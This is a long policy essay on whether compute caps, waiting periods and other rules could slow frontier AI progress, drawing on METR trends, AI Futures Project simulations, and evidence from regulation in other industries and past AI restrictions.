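The acceleration is also a problem for the model. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, a fall in the doubling time from 196 to 89 days requires compute to grow more than twice as fast. METR is confident that compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but it measured a benchmark index there rather than time horizons, so its finding does not directly contradict the model.

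Compute could still explain the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that pace came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers had previously used little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. This can happen only once, and growth should slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total. METR's results from Anthropic, which run to October 2026, don't yet show a slowdown. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make it a poor baseline.

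Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons themselves are too long. He compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks that a program can grade. At 80% success, the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart. If Naam is right, month-long projects are further away than the table suggests, and a rule that halves the growth rate would delay them by more months.

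### Algorithms that need little compute

Many proposed caps would restrict only training runs above a certain size. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much research could continue under a cap. He listed 36 innovations used in two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to work out how many operations and how much hardware the experiments had needed. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips.

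A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that laboratories commonly used for training in 2023 and 2024. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading a training run across many processors, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware would have ruled it out even though a limit on operations would not.

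Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued under a cap of 10^25 operations per training run, then after five years a developer could match a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today with about 4 × 10^22 operations. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to stop capability from rising.

Barnett thinks safety is probably worth some loss of speed, but concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Most of the gaps in his count make research appear to need less compute than it does. The count leaves out failed experiments, follow-up work that checks whether an idea still helps at larger scale, and all unpublished work at closed laboratories. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and so misses the methods behind reasoning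 models. It also treats all 36 innovations as equal, although half of the ideas may not account for half of the progress. The count may also overstate the compute needed, because researchers short of compute would probably waste less of it.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. Barnett expects that caps around those levels might slow research, although they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier training in 2025.

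His result can be consistent with Whitfill's model, in which algorithms depend entirely on experimental compute. A successful idea can take little compute to demonstrate even if finding a steady supply of such ideas takes a lot, because most experiments fail. Under Whitfill's second equation, research also continues when compute stops growing. If experimental compute had been rising fourfold a year and then froze, with λ equal to 1, algorithms would still be improving at half their old rate about nine months later. The two accounts differ over the long run, when research under a freeze slows towards nothing in Whitfill's model but may not in Barnett's.

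### Four ways to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project has simulated more specific rules. It set out four in the summer of 2026, shortly after laboratory employees published their letter on pacing. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes them as tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until something better is ready.

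The next option sets minimum shares of compute for two uses. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much of the work is both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would be paying for results that its rivals could also use. Companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The proposal therefore starts the safety share at around 5% and raises it once the publication rules seem to work.

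Companies could also use sales to customers to get around the rule. A company could hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The group proposes that companies agree not to do either.

Instead of setting minimum shares, a government could require that any AI used in AI research finished its training at least nine months earlier. This rule would barely slow research while AI contributes little to it and would slow it most when AI contributes a lot, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research have little reason to object. The public would also get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it.

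The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the number is enormous by aviation standards. Companies could choose the least burdensome way to become safer, which may not be to slow down. The AI Futures Project considered this the ideal rule if done well, but has since argued against relying on it for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours caps on research compute over Amodei's idea of blocking models that lack matching safety improvements. The change of mind seems right, given how much assessors would have to guess.

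### From a rule to a delay

The group estimates the effects of such rules with a simulation it released in December 2025. The simulation tracks training compute and software efficiency, which together determine how capable the best AI is. Research makes the software more efficient, and research depends on compute for experiments and on the labour of people and AI systems. More capable AI supplies more of this labour, which contributes to further progress, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

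A rule changes one of these inputs. Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers leaves less for research, while a waiting period replaces the newest AI researchers with older models. The group runs the simulation with and without the rule and compares when AI reaches a milestone. It repeats this with many values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median delay. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns readers not to trust this or any other model completely. That version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

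Lifland applied the simulation to Amodei's proposals in December 2026. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. Starting one pretraining run six weeks late, as Anthropic has decided to do, would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

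A waiting period applies to every generation of models, so the AI doing the research is always two or three months older than the company's best model. This slows progress only a little at first, when people still do much of the work. By the time AI can do all of it, the delay is roughly as long as the waiting period. The delay then keeps growing, because each model arrives late and its successor is also held back. By the white-collar milestone, it is nearly twice the waiting period.

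The six-week delay to pretraining happens only once. During it, the company's researchers keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the pretraining run can then use what they find, so the company recovers most of the lost time. The simulation may overstate this recovery. It usually multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by the current efficiency of its software, as if this week's discovery had also improved every past training run. Losing six weeks of training changes such a large total very little. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than 2 to 3 days.

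His figures for waiting periods are probably too high for the rule Amodei has proposed. They are based on a wait of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use minor upgrades immediately. The figures for 14 days are likewise based on the rule staying in force throughout the takeoff, whereas Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

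### Cutting research compute tenfold

Cuts in research compute have much larger effects. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the simulation in which a discovery improves only later training. With a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs, the takeoff takes about 6 times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8), so a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would last about nine years. The stock of chips is held fixed in both cases.

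Progress falls tenfold at first and then partly recovers. Capability is a stock that training adds to, and it grows at the rate

r = (T × S) / K

where T is the operations a company spends on training each year, S is the efficiency of its software and K is the capability accumulated so far. Cutting T to a tenth cuts r to a tenth. But research continues at a reduced rate, so S keeps rising, and each year's training becomes more valuable relative to the stock. Growth picks up until capability and software are improving at the same rate.

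The final slowdown N depends on how far research effort falls, written f, and on how quickly software gets harder to improve, for which β again stands:

N^(1+β) = f × 10^β

If β is 1 and research effort falls by a factor of 3.6, N is the square root of 36, or 6. When ideas run out quickly, N approaches the full 10, because the company has less hardware at each level of capability and must make up for it with better software, which is very hard to find. When ideas stay easy to find, N is only the factor by which research effort falls.

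The minimum shares would make a smaller cut than this. The AI Futures Project assumes that 5% of compute remains for capability research and that the published safety work contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% would. For a company that had been using 50%, this is a fivefold cut, which by the same relation makes the takeoff about 3.5 times as long. So a lasting limit on compute multiplies the length of a takeoff, while a waiting period adds a few months. The longer takeoff also makes compute limits harder to sustain, since a government must enforce them for years and the group doubts that the United States could hold back alone for much more than one year.

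The two measures also slow progress at different stages. A constant share of compute adds most of its extra time early, at fairly low levels of capability. The AI Futures Project would prefer that time later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A waiting period fits this preference better because its effect grows as AI contributes more to research.

### Compute overhang

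A restriction can delay progress and then allow some of the delayed progress to happen all at once. Factories may keep making chips while developers are forbidden to use them for larger models, and when the rule ends, the leading laboratories can scale up in one step. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for such a jump. First, governments must drop the restriction suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the restriction.

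Whitfill's estimates imply that training compute and algorithms have contributed about equally to growth in the time horizon. At a doubling time of seven months, two years of ordinary progress lengthen the horizon about elevenfold. Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for those two years but doesn't restrict experiments. By Whitfill's equations, better algorithms still lengthen the horizon about 3.3-fold. If developers have enough chips to return to the old trend when the freeze ends, the horizon soon grows by another 3.3-fold, and the freeze causes no lasting delay. If the government freezes experiments as well, the extra chips produce the same jump, but developers have missed many algorithmic improvements that they can't recover by buying hardware. They end up below the old trend and need time to return to it.

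Capping only training runs is therefore a poor way to pause AI progress temporarily, because the delay disappears when the cap is lifted and society then faces the sharpest rise in capability.

Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for customers leaves a similar reserve, because those chips can train models or run experiments once the rule lapses. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of unused research capacity "dry tinder" and worries about it mostly in international agreements, which could last for years and let a great deal of it build up. For those agreements, it proposes an arrangement that would let countries destroy one another's compute if the agreement broke down. Even a full pause on training would let some progress accumulate, because companies could generate training data beforehand and people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

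The end of a waiting period causes little sudden progress, because a company gains at most the use of models that are 60 or 90 days newer. A cap that rises on a known schedule also avoids a sudden jump, provided the government does not abolish it early. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, prefers such a cap to a pause because nobody knows in advance when extra time would be most valuable, and a pause that ends too early may leave less time when it matters. The essay proposes a hard limit on research compute, a tax below the limit that rises with use, and a separate cap on individual training runs to make evasion harder. The rising cap is similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which they arrived at for entirely different reasons.

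Limiting the chips themselves would leave nothing to release, but at the cost to ordinary users that IFP objects to.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. If they can, limits on compute will slow progress less than Whitfill's model predicts, and waiting periods will slow it more, because they act directly on AI labour. If progress is instead constrained by experiments, limits on compute will have more effect and waiting periods less.

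Whitfill and his co-authors show how their result changes when labour enters the second equation. Suppose that compute, labour and algorithms had all been growing at the same rate, and that labour's share in producing new algorithms, α, is one half. If compute growth halves and labour keeps growing as before, the time horizon grows at 62.5% of its old rate, compared with 50% in the original model, and reaching month-long tasks takes 83 months instead of 103. AI progress could even speed up after a government halved compute growth, if AI made the supply of labour grow three times as fast. Reaching month-long tasks would then take 46 months, compared with 52 with no limit on compute and no extra labour.

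That last case overstates how much labour could contribute. AI researchers run on chips, so a cap on all research compute would restrict them too. The formula also lets labour substitute for experiments without limit, but at some point a thousand more AI researchers would presumably add very little if they had no chips to test their ideas on.

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, research effort during a takeoff depends mostly on experimental compute, and extra labour adds less and less as automation proceeds, so a tenfold cut in compute has a large effect. The estimate of how much experiments matter comes from a poll of AI researchers, who have never worked in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

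The best evidence on the other side is the acceleration at Anthropic, where better labour seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in compute. This surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check it. Staff also told METR that AI was mainly assisting them, so the same pattern may not hold once AI does the work alone.

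A smaller METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, measured both labour and experiments in dollars. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though it regards this figure as very uncertain. Six AI models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for experiments and running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have improved it by roughly 4% for the same money. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had produced no real improvement. Stronger models have come out since the experiment.

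## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

The simulations rest on assumptions about how AI developers would respond to a rule. Other industries have been regulated for decades, so economists can study what firms did. But rules tend to arrive together with other changes, such as rising costs, weaker demand or an accident that frightens buyers, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The most convincing studies compare firms or products that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not. They mostly count patents or new products, which are imperfect measures of innovation.

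### Labour rules that start at 50 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A firm just below that size therefore has less reason to innovate, because a successful invention would make it grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, look for this effect in data on about 182,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

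In France, the share of firms that file patents rises almost in a straight line with firm size until just below 50 employees, where it suddenly drops. Above 50, it rises more slowly than before. Britain and the US, which have no similar jump in labour rules at 50 employees, do not seem to show this flattening. A second test uses changes in foreign demand, which French exporters cannot control. A 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than their size would predict. The threshold is the only obvious reason for those firms to differ.

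Aghion and colleagues use a model to extend this finding to the whole economy. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of this loss comes from firms well above the threshold, so the 5.7% estimate is less certain than the dip just below 50 employees.

The lost patents were almost all for incremental improvements. The rules did not reduce radical innovation, because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to justify the cost. The rules also shifted patenting towards labour-saving automation.

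Other studies of labour law have found effects that differ in size and direction. Griffith and Macartney compared subsidiaries of multinational firms in different countries and found the reverse pattern, in which strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Acharya and his co-authors found that employment protection increased innovation across US states, perhaps because employers could no longer use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards of employees' ideas. The French comparison isolates the effect of the rule better, because countries and states differ in many ways besides their labour laws, but it covers only one country's rules.

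### Privacy law and mobile apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that more than a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%.

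Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer successful apps. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. This estimate excludes any value of better privacy that consumers do not notice.

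The study lacks a clean comparison group, because GDPR covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever its developer is. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then carried out the first large clear-out in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps started to drop in late March 2018, before GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank by 8% before the law and by about 10% in the quarters after it.

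The disappearance of old apps is therefore poor evidence about GDPR. The fall in launches is better evidence, because launches also halved in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out had no effect. But launches began to fall on both platforms in the second half of 2017, before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but a crowded market would produce much the same pattern.

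Their survey of 650 German app developers gives smaller but more direct figures. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had left the business. Legal advice and data protection officers take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than a big one's, which makes compliance a barrier to entry. Average use per new app rose after the law, which is consistent with apps needing more users to cover their costs.

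### Liability and medical implants

Fear of lawsuits can also keep products off the market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Suppliers that earned little from implants began leaving the market, and makers of unrelated devices such as heart valves ran short of materials.

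Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the result would not simply reflect the products that had failed. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on other devices. The decline occurred among firms of all sizes and in patents of both high and low value.

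The decline seems to have come from supply problems rather than from patients' fear of implants after the accidents that set off these lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same patients but had better access to foreign polymers, and found that the American firms' patenting fell even relative to the foreign firms'. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

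DuPont and the other suppliers kept patenting new polymers. Implants were a small part of their business, so they could drop those risky customers without cutting research. The smaller implant industry, which depended on them, bore the loss.

Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves seem to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the disputed category. The decline did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not slow, and the devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

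Liability can even encourage innovation, because it creates demand for products that cause fewer injuries. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large US firms with higher liability insurance costs did more research relative to their size. Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. The implant case is probably an exception, because the law put most of the risk on the companies with the least to gain from staying in the market.

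### Nuclear power

The history of nuclear power is longer and much harder to interpret. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) reanalysed construction costs in seven countries, covering 58% of all power reactors ever built. He measured how much the cost per kilowatt changed each time the world's total reactor capacity doubled, counting capacity from the start of construction. Costs initially fell quickly, then started to rise, first in the United States in the late 1960s.

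| Country | Change in cost per doubling, before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| India | −7% | +54% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | −33% |

Lang calculates that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power would cost about a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing coal and gas. This is a very large extrapolation, because the early American trend comes from the first 32 gigawatts of reactors worldwide and Lang extends it to 497. He also does not investigate why costs stopped falling and began to rise, so his study cannot show that regulation was responsible.

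American nuclear plant costs began to rise about a decade before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which rules out the popular explanation that the accident caused the reversal. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* put the increase between March 1967 and March 1968 at 15 to 20%. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points. The rest came from more expensive borrowing, longer schedules, changing interpretations of safety requirements and allowances for further changes. Some of these pressures also raised the cost of coal and oil plants.

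*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the later rise in costs using detailed accounts of a single reactor design. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Extra concrete and steel explain much less. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a 1980 estimate that the volume of materials had generally grown by 25 to 50% since the early 1970s, far too little to account for the total increase.

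Rules can also raise indirect costs. The last edition of the government's cost database, from 1988, attributed part of the increase to safety rules. Builders had to redo finished work when requirements changed, and designers had to produce extremely precise analyses. The database also cited rushed engineering and low morale, which it attributed partly to the rules, but it did not list how much each cause contributed. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explains only part of that increase.

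Comparisons between countries suggest that institutions affect nuclear costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* notes that South Korea's costs fell almost throughout its nuclear programme, so rising costs are not inherent in the technology. According to McMahon, in *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West*, plants in South Korea and China cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with more than $8,000 in the West. The MIT study he describes recommends proven construction management to reduce Western costs. South Korea also regulates reactor safety, so having safety rules does not by itself explain the gap. The American record is decent evidence that changing the rules during construction raises costs, but nobody has shown that regulation caused most of the rise.

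### New medicines

Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the effectiveness requirement deterred innovation, and the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the law. But Congress passed it in response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. That disaster would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the new law, and comparing the years before and after 1962 can't separate the law's effect from the disaster's.

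Later research on medical regulation is mixed. Galasso and Luo cite a 2023 study by Rogers in which deregulation was associated with more new medical technologies. They also cite Grennan and Town, who found in 2020 that stricter quality requirements helped the adoption of coronary stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) by easing concerns about quality. A rule that delays a product's release can therefore speed up its adoption afterwards.

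The length of the delay also depends on the regulator. Before a 1992 law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge companies fees, its median review time for a new drug was 26.6 months. Between 2012 and 2022 the median was 9.9 months, and approvals had risen, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Manufacturers still had to prove that their drugs worked. Faster review did not remove the cost of the clinical trials that come before it, and Peltzman's argument is mostly about that cost.

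### Whether rules can increase innovation

The economist Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations whose savings partly or fully cover the cost of compliance. In the strong form of this idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, the savings exceed the cost. But Porter thought US product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held innovation back, and in 1990 he called for an overhaul of it.

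Abiri uses the hypothesis to argue that governments can keep pace in AI without giving up safety. His main support is a 2018 meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb, which he says confirms that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation. But the meta-analysis is about competitiveness, and Abiri's own footnote describes its finding as higher productivity under strict but flexible rules. A factory can become more productive by wasting less material, without inventing anything. Jaffe and Palmer measured innovation itself in 1997. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, they found that environmental standards raised research spending but did not necessarily lead to more successful patent applications. Some of the extra spending may have gone to compliance.

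Abiri also has data from finance, where Britain's regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. The sandbox reportedly cut authorisation time by 40%, which suggests that the usual process had been slowing firms down. Firms that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but this is probably largely because the firms that got through were better.

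The rest of the case relies more on analogy. Abiri credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with the rise of Tesla, but one successful company cannot show what would have happened without the mandate. He presents a survey among early evidence on AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets. He accepts that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Among small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

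Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. The evidence from implants and reactors fits that conclusion fairly well, but it does not support the stronger claim that safety rules have no drawbacks.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments wrote these rules to protect workers, privacy or patients, and any loss of innovation was a side effect. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to compute caps and waiting periods, which are meant to slow AI, but they are more relevant to disclosure duties and outside audits. If such duties and audits reduced AI progress by 5.7%, as the French labour rules reduced innovation, METR's original seven-month doubling time would lengthen by about 13 days. This figure only illustrates scale, since nobody has measured the effect for AI.

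Fixed compliance costs would affect start-ups that build products on AI models much as they affected app developers and small banks. They matter less at the frontier, where the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than compliance costs do. Proposals like Anthropic's also exempt all but the largest developers. The French evidence suggests that some companies would stay just under the threshold for exemption. If that threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, staying under it would hold them back less each year as algorithms improve.

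The liability case is the closest match to AI. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same problem could arise, because harms are hard to predict and small firms may go bankrupt before they can pay for them. Like DuPont, a large AI developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries. If a medical start-up went bankrupt and its patients could sue the developer of the underlying model, the developer might stop serving medicine. AI would then spread more slowly in medicine, while frontier research continued almost unchanged. Gans uses the implant result to warn that even the prospect of regulation could delay adoption. Open-weight models would reduce the effect of a developer's withdrawal, as foreign polymers did for foreign implant makers, because a developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded.

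Nuclear power is a better comparison for data centres than for models. Builders construct each reactor on its own site, and a new safety requirement could force them to tear out finished work. An AI developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so one approval could cover millions of users. The approval would add very little expense per user, but a delay would affect all of them at once.

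If reviewing an AI model took 9.9 months, as on the FDA's schedule, the time horizon of the best models would more than double during the review at the pace METR originally reported. Unlike a drug awaiting approval, an unreleased model can help its maker develop the next one. To slow the laboratories, rules modelled on drug approval would therefore have to cover internal use as well.

These studies contain nothing like the growing delays in the simulations of waiting periods, so past data cannot settle how much a restriction on AI research would slow progress. When a developer abandons an app, other developers can still write the next one. The French estimates also average over thousands of companies, most of them far from any technological frontier. In AI, a handful of developers set the pace, and a single one that found a way around a rule could undo much of the rule's effect.

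## What happened when AI was restricted

Governments and companies have restricted AI several times since 2023. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, several companies delayed releasing AI products in the European Union, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. Only the Italian block comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside decision changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the timing and scope of their pauses, and nobody can observe how their models would have developed without the pauses.

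### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data in bulk to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. During the block, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology.

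Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They counted releases, finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then returned to normal.

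Only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a typical day, so the estimated drop amounts to roughly 23 missing releases among some 960 Italians. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and programmers with no listed organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had done less work because they spent time getting around the block. Google searches in Italy for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and fell back over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor was about 9% higher that week.

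The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. They added Spain, increased the sample to more than 36,000 programmers, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of programmers' work, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that a project collects.

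The average combined different results for beginners and experts. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers did less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the ChatGPT of 2023 may have held beginners back by giving them answers they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

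A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block began. It also finds a rise in VPN searches that ended when the block did. These studies still count anyone who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT as blocked, so losing access probably had a larger effect than they measured. But many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, which limited how many people could use one at work.

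These estimates range from a loss to a small gain for some users, depending on which programmers and kinds of output the economists counted. The block probably had a modest effect on Italian programming. A similar block today would probably cause a larger loss, because models have become much better at writing code. None of the studies measured the pace of AI development, and there was little reason to expect an effect on it, since the Italian authority had restricted one product in one country.

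### Products that reached Europe late

Delays in the EU have lasted much longer than the Italian block. Companies usually chose to delay, either because a regulator had objected or because they expected trouble under European law.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's assistant Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
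| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees many US technology companies in the EU, was involved in the first two cases. It said in June 2023 that Google had not supplied the privacy assessment it needed before Bard could launch. A year later it asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta responded by postponing its assistant as well. (Kreitmeir and Raschky list Bard among the alternatives that Italians kept during the ChatGPT block, but Google had not yet opened it to the EU.)

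Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to make their products work with rivals' products. It argued that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. But the software update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many Europeans would have had to wait for a version in their own language anyway, so the law cannot explain the whole five months.

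The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after all of these decisions, so companies could not yet have been breaking them. They may still have held products back in anticipation, as app developers seem to have done before the GDPR. This timing fits GovAI's finding that data protection explains the delays better than the AI Act does.

For the largest developers, complying with the Act may also have required little new safety work. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets both the Act's code of practice and a Californian transparency law. By the company's own account, the framework builds on procedures it already had, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

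Investment figures are a poor way to judge the Act's effect. European AI companies were raising far less money than American ones before it existed, and it took effect during a boom in US spending on data centres, so the gap would probably have widened even if the Act had done nothing. A better test would compare European companies that must follow its stricter rules with similar ones that do not.

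The delays slowed adoption in Europe, in Meta's case by about a year and a half. They are much weaker evidence that restrictions slow frontier development, because the companies kept developing and selling their models elsewhere. If the delays slowed research at all, they did so through lost revenue and feedback, and nobody has measured that loss.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted development directly in 2026. Each pause covered only part of the company's work.

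| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks, November to January | The start of pretraining for its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

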